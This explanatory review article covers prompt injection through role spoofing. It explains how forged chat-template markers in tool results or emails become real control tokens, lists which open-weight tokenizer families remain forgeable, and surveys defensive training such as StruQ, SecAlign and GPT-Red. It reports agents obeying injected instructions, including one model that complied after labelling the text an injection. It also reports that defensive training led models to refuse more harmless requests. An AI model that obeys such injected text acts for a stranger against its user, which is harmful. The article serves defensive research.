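# Attacks on the Trust Tags of Language Models Trained to Ignore Untrusted Instructions

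## How a model is told who is speaking

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Companies train these models to work as assistants and, increasingly, as agents that read email, fetch web pages and run commands for a person by calling software tools and reading the output. Strangers write much of that output. A web page or an email can contain instructions, and an agent that follows them is acting for whoever wrote them. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that place instructions in text the model was meant to treat as data.

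Developers defend against untrusted instructions partly by having software mark each stretch of text with a trust tag that identifies its source. Training teaches the model an instruction hierarchy, the rule that instructions from more trusted sources override those from less trusted ones. This defence depends on the tags being reliable. If a stranger's text can pass for the user's, the training helps the attacker, because the model has learned to do what users ask.

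### From a list of messages to a sequence of tokens

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email in an inbox, and the email, sent by a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to wire money to a bank account. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) opens with an attack of this kind.

The application that runs the agent stores the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, which is the speaker or source assigned to it. Just before the model writes the summary, the list holds four messages: a system message with the developer's directions, the user's request, the assistant's call to the email tool, and the tool's result, which is the stranger's email.

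A model continues a single sequence, so the list of messages must first be flattened by a chat template, a set of formatting rules that ships with the model. In a typical format, the template writes an opening marker for each message, then the role name, the content and a closing marker. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library for open models, describes two chat models that are built on the same base model but use different formats. One encloses the user's messages in markers, and the other names each speaker. Many templates also end by opening an assistant message, which the model fills with its reply. Hugging Face warns that without this opening the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, so the tags affect what the model does next as well as recording what came before.

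The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens. An algorithm designed to split text into as few pieces as possible produced 151,643 of them. The other three are control tokens, reserved entries that mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn rather than representing text. Later models have more control tokens. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) counts eight that the template of Qwen3.8-27B emits.

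The model then converts each token number into an embedding vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The rest of the computation uses these vectors, not the original characters. A control token has its own vector, which the model processed at every genuine message boundary during the later stages of training.

A control token also has a written form, its marker, which anyone can type. In the Qwen3 models, the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that those characters can reach the model either as the single reserved token or as six ordinary word pieces, and that both decode to the same text. The audit log shows the same string either way, so someone reading the prompt cannot tell which one the model received.

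The user's request and the line about the bank account are now in one sequence, made of the same kind of vectors. Only a few tokens placed in front of them distinguish their sources.

### Roles and their rank

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces roles to a formatting trick from about 2020, when people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that a model that merely continued text would continue it with an answer. ChatGPT turned these labels into tags that software inserts and users cannot edit. Developers then added a tool role for the results of function calls, and agents later came to receive nearly everything from outside through it. Reasoning models got a role for private working. These roles now serve as a security system, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

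Developers also rank the roles. OpenAI's documentation for its harmony format gives the order of priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, combine several vendors' documents into a ranking of authority that puts tool outputs, web pages, uploaded files and text quoted in a user's message at the lowest level. A single tag for the whole user message can't show that the quoted text has less authority than the user's own words. The vendors disagree in places, for instance on how much weight to give the assistant's earlier turns.

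### A simple rule that works

As long as real control tokens never occur inside message content, the source of a piece of text should be easy to find. It is the role named after the last real message-opening token before the text. For the email, that role is "tool", whatever the email contains.

Edelman and colleagues show how little machinery this takes. They build a transformer, the standard design for language models, with two layers and one attention head in each. An attention head scores the current and earlier positions in the sequence and reads mainly from those that score highest. In the first layer, each token looks at the token just before it and records whether that was a real opening token or a typed imitation of one. In the second layer, position $j$ receives the score

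$$\kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}})$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise. The two $s$ terms carry the first layer's record of whether a real or imitation opening token came immediately before, and are close to 1 if one did. The term $\kappa j$ favours recent positions, and $\beta$ is large enough that recency alone never outweighs a role name that follows an opening token. The head therefore attends to the latest such role name.

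The construction's security depends on $\eta$, the weight it gives to imitations. With $\eta = 0$, it provably identifies whether the user or a tool sent the message being answered, in every conversation up to a chosen maximum length, whatever the attacker typed. With $\eta = 1$, an imitation counts as much as the real thing, so the construction can accept the attacker's role name as the sender's. The two settings compute the same thing when a conversation contains no imitations, so training on ordinary conversations gives a model no reason to end up with $\eta = 0$.

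Real formats also complicate the rule. Qwen puts tool results inside a user turn, wrapped in their own markers, and describes them as "special user messages". Applied literally, the rule would return "user" for the stranger's email, so for Qwen it must also check for an open tool-result marker. OpenAI's harmony format puts the tool's name where the role name would go. The model has to learn these differences, though they don't make the rule hard.

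### What the attacker controls

Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the characters of one tool result, and not the system prompt, the user's task, the tool descriptions or the server configuration. An attacker can gain this control by sending an email or putting up a web page. The attacker chooses the characters, but the defender's tokenizer turns them into tokens. However, the attacker usually knows the format, because anyone can download an open-weight model with its template and markers. Yang and colleagues observe that keeping the format secret therefore offers no protection.

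Some experiments test direct prompt injection, where the attack is in the user's own message, rather than indirect injection, where it arrives in a document or tool result. A user already has a user's authority, so they gain only by posing as a source with more authority, such as the system message or the model's own reasoning. These experiments still show how models read tags. A jailbreak differs from both kinds of injection because it targets the model's safety training and needs no trusted instruction to override.

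Papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the instructions in the attacker's text, but they define success differently. Zhan and colleagues count a success when the attacker's tool appears among the tool calls in the model's next output, while Yang and colleagues look for an injected string in the reply, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

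A middling rate can also mislead because models decline some tasks no matter who asks. To correct for this, Edelman and colleagues tested the same tasks as requests from an attacker and from the real user, using the office tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the attacker's tasks when the request came from a forged conversation inside a tool result, and 49.8% when it came from the real user. The model therefore seems to have hardly any defence against this attack, although the first figure alone would suggest a defence that works about half the time.

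### Four routes to a false identity

The stranger can make the line about the bank account count as the user's by typing forged markers into the email, so that the tool result appears to end and a user's message appears to begin. If the tokenizer converts these markers into real control tokens, the model receives the same tokens that the application uses to mark a boundary. The simple rule then returns "user", so even a model that followed it perfectly would be fooled.

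If the tokenizer breaks the same characters into ordinary word pieces, the email contains only look-alike markers, and the rule gives the right answer. The attack then works only to the extent that the model relies on something other than the rule, such as the markers' resemblance to real ones.

An attacker can imitate a trusted source without copying its markers, by writing the way a user writes or the way the model itself reasons. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the source of text from how it sounds, and that this is why a command hidden in a web page can hijack an agent. Putting the plain word "User:" in front of a command is a borderline case, since it names a role without copying any marker from the template.

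In the remaining route, the application itself can attach the wrong tag. The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on intended model behaviour, stated that the application always sets the role and the model never does. It also described the user role as covering input from end users or serving as "a catch-all" for data. If an application pastes a stranger's email into the user's message, the email gets the user role without the stranger having to forge anything.

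These failures need repairs in different places. When a typed marker becomes a real control token, or the application mislabels the text, the tags are wrong before the model sees them, so improving how the model reads tags does not help. With look-alike markers and imitated style, the tags are right but the model uses them incorrectly.

### How a taxonomy of attacks sorts them

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, classifies injections differently, by how the attacker builds the text rather than by how the text arrives or what it is for. Each of its six classes corresponds to something an attacker can change while keeping the request the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the response.

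Structural spoofing is the class of attacks that fake an instruction's apparent source. It has five techniques. An attacker can write role labels or separator lines in plain text, copy the template's control tokens, disguise the instruction as configuration or other trusted data, invent earlier turns of the conversation, or fake a tool's result.

PIAtlas classifies only the text, so it gives a forged marker the same label whether or not the tokenizer turns it into a control token. A message in the user's voice with no role label falls under social engineering, the class for text that gives the model reasons to comply. The taxonomy leaves out delivery, so it doesn't cover cases where the software labels text wrongly. One class in PIAtlas therefore covers two of the four routes and parts of a third.

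The labelled data suggest that attackers care about where their text appears to come from. Damianakis and Psounis found structural spoofing, a class broad enough to include any tag that presents a message as a notice to the model, in 35% of 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks. The share was 76% in a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences. These figures count attempts, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to that competition and one other achieved their goal. Even so, the benchmarks are a poor stand-in for attackers like those in the competition, who faked their source about twice as often.

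### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison (2024) relayed the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that tokenizers which convert typed markers into control tokens create a weakness equivalent to SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the visitor types punctuation that ends the data early, so the database runs the rest as a command. The remedy for tokenizers is similar to the one for SQL injection. The application inserts control tokens by number, and the tokenizer treats everything in the content as ordinary text.

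Forged markers that become real control tokens work like SQL injection, but the comparison fails once that flaw is fixed. A database follows a fixed grammar, and once a program passes a value separately from the command, nothing in the value can run. A language model has no such grammar. It processes an email with the same weights as the user's request, and only training makes it treat the two differently.

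Yang and colleagues built a tokenizer that cannot produce a control token from message text. They tested it on five open-weight models whose system message stated the task but did not warn about injected instructions. The tokenizer made almost no difference when an injected instruction had no markers around it. These injections succeeded 62.4% of the time with the new tokenizer and 62.5% with standard tokenization.

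## Training a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources

Even a correct trust tag gives no protection if the model ignores it. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, normally teaches a model to follow instructions anywhere in its input. Defensive training adds examples in which the model should ignore some of those instructions. A typical example contains two instructions from different sources, and the model learns to follow only the trusted one.

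### Ranking the messages

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed the order of priority that OpenAI's harmony format now uses, though its version had no separate developer role. Control tokens already separated messages from different sources, and the paper added training to make the model treat them differently.

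Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and the model should follow it. For example, if the system message sets up a car-selling assistant and the user asks for replies in Spanish, the assistant should switch to Spanish. A misaligned instruction either conflicts with the higher-ranked ones, as when the user orders the assistant to sell a car for a dollar, or is unrelated to them, as when the user asks about the Navier–Stokes equation. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction and continue its task, or refuse if it can't continue.

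The researchers generated the training examples largely with other language models. For aligned instructions, one of these models wrote a compound request, such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish", and split it into parts. The researchers spread the parts over messages of different ranks and trained their model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they usually trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

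In one of their examples, the task is to list the main verbs in a passage. The passage says that the model is now a greeting bot and tells it to output only a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", which are verbs from the injected text. To collect answers like this, the researchers added a system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They threw out the cases where the injection still worked, then removed the system message and trained on the rest.

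For web pages, the researchers made the simplifying assumption that every instruction in a search result or tool output counts as misaligned. An attacker model wrote the injections. It learned to do so through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The attacker was rewarded for confusing the target model.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a copy that had received only the ordinary training. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests, which included attempts to extract the system message. It also rose by up to 34% against jailbreaks, password extraction and injections through tools other than the browser, all of which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. Training worked much better than stating the ranking in a system message. However, the trained model refused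 more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke such refusals, one of which used harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks.

Wallace and colleagues take the model's improvement on unfamiliar attacks as a sign that it had internalised the hierarchy. The model had clearly learned more than a list of attack phrases. But a model that had only become more likely to refuse anything resembling an attack would also improve on these tests, and it would refuse harmless inputs that look like attacks too.

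### Two channels and a filter

OpenAI did not release an implementation of this method, so academic work shows the mechanism more clearly. Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, is the first author of StruQ, which slightly predates the OpenAI paper, and of three methods that build on StruQ.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two ranks: a prompt, which the model should obey, and data, which it should only process. The application passes them separately to software called the front end, which joins them with control tokens added to the vocabulary for this purpose. The front end also deletes the written form of those tokens from the data, repeating the deletion until none remain.

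A new control token has no learned vector, so Chen and colleagues started each one with the vector of the ordinary word or symbol it replaced, then adjusted it during training. Starting from random values made the model much less useful.

Half of the training examples are ordinary. In a quarter, the data ends with an instruction borrowed from another example. In the remaining quarter, the data contains a made-up answer followed by a borrowed instruction, each behind an invented marker, so that the first task seems finished and a new one seems to have begun. (Examples that have no data part stay as they are.) In every case the model learns to answer the real prompt. If $x$ is the input with its injection and $y_w$ is the answer to the real prompt, training minimises

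$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

which makes the right answer more probable.

The injected instructions in StruQ's training data are ordinary requests from the same collection as the real prompts, so the model can't recognise them by their wording. The same sentence may be a command in one example and data in another, depending on which side of the control tokens it is on. BIPIA, a similar defence, took its training injections from a different collection than its real instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect that this let the model learn to distrust one kind of instruction rather than any instruction in the data part of the input, and that this partly explains why StruQ did better in their comparison.

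StruQ was tested on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral. A forged exchange written with the models' genuine markers succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended models and never against the defended ones. No hand-written attack in the main tests succeeded more than 2% of the time against the defended models. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that injections using the genuine markers would still work without the filter. They also tried nine near-miss versions of the markers, most of which the filter lets through. These succeeded at most 1% of the time, so the training seems to have taught the model to distinguish its control tokens from imitations. However, the strongest injections that an automated search had tuned against the defended models still succeeded in more than half of cases.

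### Penalising the wrong answer

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this weakness to StruQ's training objective, which raises the probability of the right answer but doesn't directly lower the probability of the attacker's answer. In a classifier with two categories, raising one probability would lower the other by the same amount. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can produce $V^L$ responses of length $L$, so making one response more likely may take very little probability from any other particular response.

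SecAlign therefore shows the model both a desirable and an undesirable response to each input. In one training example, the trusted instruction asks for a Python function that performs the task given in the data. The data reads "Determine whether a number is prime", followed by "Do dinosaurs exist?", a question borrowed from another example. The desirable response, $y_w$, is the Python function, and the undesirable response, $y_l$, states that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to label the responses, because the dataset already contains the correct answer to each instruction, and the answer to the borrowed question serves as $y_l$.

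The method trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a technique that developers also use to fit models to human preferences:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The difference $\Delta(y)$ measures how much training has changed the log probability of a response $y$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, scales the differences. At the start the two models are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training leaves the Python function as likely as before but lowers the log probability of the dinosaur answer by 20, the number inside $\sigma$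 becomes $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the loss falls to about 0.13.

StruQ and SecAlign were both tested on two models that companies had already tuned as assistants. The strongest attack tested succeeded 27% and 45% of the time against StruQ, and 1% and 8% of the time against SecAlign. Automated searches against the defended models produced these attacks, and SecAlign's training included nothing like them. The models' scores for ordinary helpfulness did not fall with SecAlign.

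That last result did not hold for larger models and agent tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo's office tasks, the web-navigation benchmark WASP, and SEP, a set of general instructions with injections.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: user's tasks completed without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
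| AgentDojo: attack success rate | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP: user's tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP: attacker's task completed | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| SEP: attack success rate | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

SecAlign's perfect security score on AgentDojo means little, because the model completed hardly any of the user's tasks. In training, injections always came at the end of the untrusted text, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, even when the user had written it. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning instead. It also has the model generate both the preferred and the rejected answers before training starts, so that training doesn't push it towards an older model's style. Finally, it puts untrusted text in a new role called "input".

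The jump in completed AgentDojo tasks is specific to this version of Llama, which often failed to produce a usable tool call before training. Results on Qwen3.6-27B are probably more typical: the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%. The training also does not seem to stop models from working with instructions in data as text. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of sentences that were themselves commands, the defended Llama paraphrased 78.9% of them correctly and the undefended one 19.8%. The undefended model failed mostly because it carried out the commands instead of paraphrasing them.

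Another variant takes less compute and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) train five new vectors with the StruQ objective and place them before the input. A developer who doesn't need the protection can omit the vectors and use the original model. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on the largest benchmark, about as rarely as against fully trained defences. Against attacks tuned by automated search, the vectors only cut the success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%.

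### Training against a live attacker

These academic methods use simulated injections that are fixed before training starts. In OpenAI's 2026 training, a second model generates new attacks while the first is being trained.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, keep the order of the 2024 paper but add the developer role below the system message, citing the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They also turn the ranking into a formal rule. Start with $B$ as every response the model could give, and go through the roles from the top. If $C$ contains the responses that a role would accept, that role narrows the choice as follows:

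$$B \leftarrow B \cap C \quad \text{unless nothing would be left}$$

If the system message requires valid JSON, a data format, and the user asks for Spanish, the model should give a response that satisfies both. If the user asks for plain prose instead, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

Applied literally, this rule would let agents follow instructions they should ignore. If a user asks an agent to summarise an email that says to wire money, the agent can do both, so it would follow the email's instruction unless a higher-ranked message forbids transfers. The 2024 training avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a tool output as misaligned.

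Each IH-Challenge task consists of a high-ranked message with a simple rule (such as never to reveal a certain PIN), a lower-ranked message with an empty slot, and a short Python program that checks whether the response kept the rule. An attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It proposes a text, sees how the current version of the defending model responds, and revises the text until it runs out of attempts. The defending model is rewarded for keeping the rule.

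The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the work. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the average score on tests of needless refusal dropped from 95% to 83%.

They trained GPT-5 Mini this way, and its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the trained model, with an average of 52. On an internal set of prompt injections against agents, robustness rose from 44% to 100%, but that set was fixed in advance. On a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88% to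 91%. In comparisons of ordinary chat, the trained model's replies were preferred slightly less often than the original's.

The attacker in IH-Challenge does not learn. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and defenders together. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. In the agent tasks, it may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it receives a reward when its injection works. The defenders receive a reward when they resist the injection and still finish the user's task. Training against several defenders at once kept the attacker from relying on a single kind of attack. The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

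OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In the most striking change, resistance to injected text that imitates the model's own private reasoning rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. GPT-Red also wrote the test attacks, and the two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training. For a harder test, OpenAI withheld some types of task and some of the strongest attacks from training. GPT-5.6's resistance on this test ranged from just over 50% to 89%. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

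*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also uses preference training. It builds each pair of answers from two text-processing instructions, one in the system message and one from the user. Each instruction has a Python program that carries it out, so running the two programs produces both answers, and no model has to write or judge them.

### Perceiving the role and obeying the ranking

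All of these methods rank text by its role, so they can help only if the model can identify that role. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the application correctly labels which inputs to trust, and that the software stops untrusted text from escaping its message. They add that fake markers may still fool the model into treating untrusted text as a trusted message.

An agent that follows the instruction in the stranger's email may have mistaken the text for something the user wrote. In that case, it failed to perceive the role but still obeyed the ranking. Or it may have recognized that the text came from a tool and followed it anyway, which is a failure to obey the ranking. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

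Some tests isolate fairly well whether a model obeys the higher-ranked instruction. In one IH-Challenge conversation, the system message bans a word and the user asks for its definition. The user isn't posing as anyone, so a model that says the word has followed the lower-ranked instruction over the higher one. Wallace and colleagues describe a very different failure, in which a search result contained text in the style of the model's reasoning. The model referred to this text as its own earlier thinking and ran the command in it. More training in ranking tools below users would not obviously help there, because the model did not treat the text as a tool's output.

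Many cases are harder to classify. GPT-Red placed one injection in a field of a tool result and worded it as a notice from the software running the test. GPT-5.4 wrote "Need heed harness injection in description" in its reasoning, and then complied. It had correctly located the text and labelled it an injection, but it may have attributed the notice to someone entitled to give orders.

Training a model to obey trusted text more strictly doesn't help if it misidentifies which text is trusted. Training can also teach it to make that distinction by including fakes of trusted text, as GPT-Red does with imitated reasoning. StruQ tested this approach in a small controlled experiment, without the filter and with markers in plain text. When borrowed instructions were the only attacks in the training data, the strongest of six test attacks succeeded 16% of the time. Adding made-up exchanges behind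 invented markers reduced this to 0%.

Even then, the model may learn to use some shortcut instead of the tag to recognise instructions falsely presented as trusted. Chen and colleagues also tried to teach a model the correct markers by training it to reject any prompt framed with the wrong ones. The strongest attack succeeded 70% of the time against that model, compared with 41% against a model with no defensive training.

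## Whether typed text can become a real control token

In the most-downloaded open-weight models, untrusted text can contain a real control token unless whoever runs the model changes the default settings. Defensive training usually assumes that this can't happen.

### Why the tokenizer converts markers

Developers usually add control tokens to the vocabulary last, and the tokenizer stores them in a separate table that pairs each marker with its token number.

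The tokenizer checks this table first. According to code comments in *fastokens 0.2.0*, a program that reads Hugging Face's tokenizer files, the tokenizer searches the text for every entry in the table and converts each match directly to its number. Only the text between matches goes through the remaining steps, which standardise the characters, cut the text roughly into words and split the words into pieces. A marker in the table is therefore never split.

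The tokenizer has to convert the chat template's markers into control tokens, or the model would never receive a real message boundary. But the stranger's email is already in the same string when the tokenizer runs, and nothing shows which markers the template wrote and which the stranger typed, so the tokenizer converts them all.

Hugging Face's library has an option, `split_special_tokens`, that is meant to stop typed text from becoming a control token. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) shows it working on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, where the marker that opens the assistant's turn becomes six ordinary tokens instead of control token 32001. Willison expected Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates to solve the problem too, but wanted confirmation.

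Software for running models at scale behaves the same way. Zhan and colleagues typed six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results on vLLM, a common program of this kind, and all six reached the model as real control tokens in both places.

### Two audits

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues checked how widespread the problem is. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would load only by running code supplied with the model, which left 256. To find each model's control tokens, they ran sample conversations through its template and recorded which added tokens appeared. They then typed the markers into a user message in various arrangements and counted the tokenizer as forgeable if any arrangement produced a control token.

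Typed text could become a real control token in all 256 tokenizers. This also happened in 99.6% of them when using the template function that Willison had hoped would be safe. With the option switched on, 56.6% were still vulnerable.

| Model family | Tokenizers | Forgeable by default | Forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
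| IBM | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 100% | 50.8% |
| All | 256 | 100% | 56.6% |

Several of these families include too few models for their percentages to mean much. The high figure for Qwen matters more because Qwen models make up almost a quarter of the sample.

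The option fails because it misses control tokens that the tokenizer's configuration doesn't declare "special". According to *Tokenizer*, in Hugging Face's documentation for the library, the option is off by default and splits only special tokens. Developers can add tokens without declaring them special. Yang and colleagues found at least one undeclared control token in 56.2% of the models, which accounts for almost all the failures. In Qwen3.8-27B, six of the eight control tokens are undeclared.

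Most of the undeclared tokens mark tool calls, tool results and reasoning. A likely reason is that the library can drop special tokens when it turns a model's output back into text. An application needs the markers around a tool call to detect the call and run it, so developers have a reason not to declare them special. But the same declaration also determines which tokens the option protects when the library tokenizes input.

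This gap is enough for the stranger's email to pass as the user's words. With the option on, the email can't open a new user message in a Qwen model. But Qwen puts tool results inside a user turn, so if the email ends the tool result, any text after that counts as the user's.

Zhan and colleagues ran a separate census of the 400 most downloaded chat models whose tokenizers loaded without custom code. They encoded every added token's marker with the option off and on, and checked which markers stayed whole. They sorted these markers by function, because different model families spell the same marker differently. Grouping models whose tokenizers behaved identically left 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, the option fails to split at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could use.

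Those 33 configurations are about half of the total, but they cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%, because the affected configurations are used by more models on average. The share of models better reflects what people actually run, though the share of configurations is a better measure of how often developers make this choice.

The affected configurations have between 1 and 19 such tokens, with a median of four. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13, GLM-4.5 has 10 and Qwen3 has 6, while Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have none. Zhan and colleagues counted a token only if typing its marker put it into a prompt that would otherwise not contain it. This excludes tokens that the template inserts anyway. An attacker could still type the marker for one of those to add a boundary in the wrong place, so the true numbers may be higher.

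The two samples probably overlap a good deal, so they are not independent evidence of how common the problem is. They do show that the result doesn't depend on one team's testing method.

### Filters

An application can also clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Stripping deletes every marker from the message, as StruQ's front end does. Masking replaces each marker with a placeholder. Escaping replaces the marker's characters with lookalikes that don't match the table.

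All three stopped forgery in the tests. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 altered markers by changing case, spacing and character encoding. Without a defence, 27.3% of these still produced a control token. The option reduced this to 5.1%, though the figure was 18.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. None of the altered markers got past the filters.

However, a filter catches only the markers on its list. It also changes the message. Zhan and colleagues object that StruQ's filter gives the same output for a marker as for an empty string, so nobody can recover the original text.

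### Control tokens that no text can produce

Yang and colleagues define the goal formally. Let $C$ be the set of control tokens that the template uses, and let $E(t)$ be the set of tokens that the tokenizer produces from a text $t$. An attacker who controls only text cannot forge a control token if

$$E(t) \cap C = \varnothing \quad \text{for every text } t$$

A standard tokenizer violates this condition when $t$ is a marker. Testing can't prove that a filter satisfies it, because tests can't cover every possible text.

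Their solution, nameless tokenization, satisfies the condition by design. The control tokens keep their numbers and learned vectors but lose the written forms by which the tokenizer would look them up. The researchers do this by copying the tokenizer and emptying the copy's table of added tokens. The copy splits ordinary text exactly as the original does, but it also breaks a typed marker into word pieces, because the marker is no longer in the table.

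The template still needs a way to insert real control tokens. The software first runs the template with a placeholder for each message. Every marker in the result must have come from the template, so the software can safely replace those markers with their token numbers. It passes everything else, including the messages, through the copied tokenizer. The method depends only on what the template writes, so the same code worked for all five model families in the experiments. The models needed no retraining.

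The guarantee holds only if the splitting algorithm cannot produce a control token by itself. Normally it cannot, because control tokens exist only as additions to the vocabulary. But Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found an exception in Kimi-K2, where five tool tokens have numbers inside the ordinary vocabulary, so emptying the table does not remove them. For this model, the encoder considers every way to split the text without using a control token and picks the one with the fewest pieces. At least one such split always exists, because the vocabulary includes all 256 single bytes.

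A developer writing such an encoder can easily get it wrong without noticing. One obvious shortcut, calling the splitting algorithm directly, bypasses the table but also skips the steps that prepare the text. Zhan and colleagues found that this version dropped leading spaces, lost some accents and returned nothing for emoji. It worked on plain markers, which are what a developer would probably test.

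Other parts of the application can also undo the protection. If a later step turns the tokens back into one string and tokenizes it again in the standard way, the forged markers become control tokens. A service that accepts token numbers directly from its callers gets no protection, because callers can send the number of a control token without typing a marker.

The French company Mistral had already designed its control tokens on the same principle. Its *Control Tokens* documentation explains that the first Mistral tokenizer treated the labels around a user's message as ordinary text, so users could type them and break the format. Later versions replaced the labels with control tokens that exist only as numbers, and the documentation writes them as text only for human readers. Mistral's library tokenizes each message separately and inserts the control tokens between messages.

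That protection depends on the software running the model, and so does whether the model's markers can be forged. Mistral points out that Hugging Face's library first builds a string and then tokenizes it, which brings back the written forms of control tokens. When Yang and colleagues tested Mistral's Ministral-3-8B with standard tokenization, its typed markers became real control tokens.

### What the remedies cost

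Nameless tokenization has almost no effect on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues tested it on 296 items from three standard language tasks, and every attack-free prompt produced the same tokens as before. Average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for standard tokenization. The difference comes from one model whose output varies slightly between runs. Zhan and colleagues' encoder likewise changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo.

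The remedies differ when a message legitimately contains markers, as a tutorial on chat templates or a log of past prompts might. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 test questions about blocks of text that included the model's own markers. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers or replace each one with "REDACTED".

| Treatment of the message | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Overall |
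|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Standard tokenization does badly because the markers reach the model as control tokens. To copy one, the model must produce a token that ends its turn, which cuts the answer short. The filters remove the text the model needs to copy.

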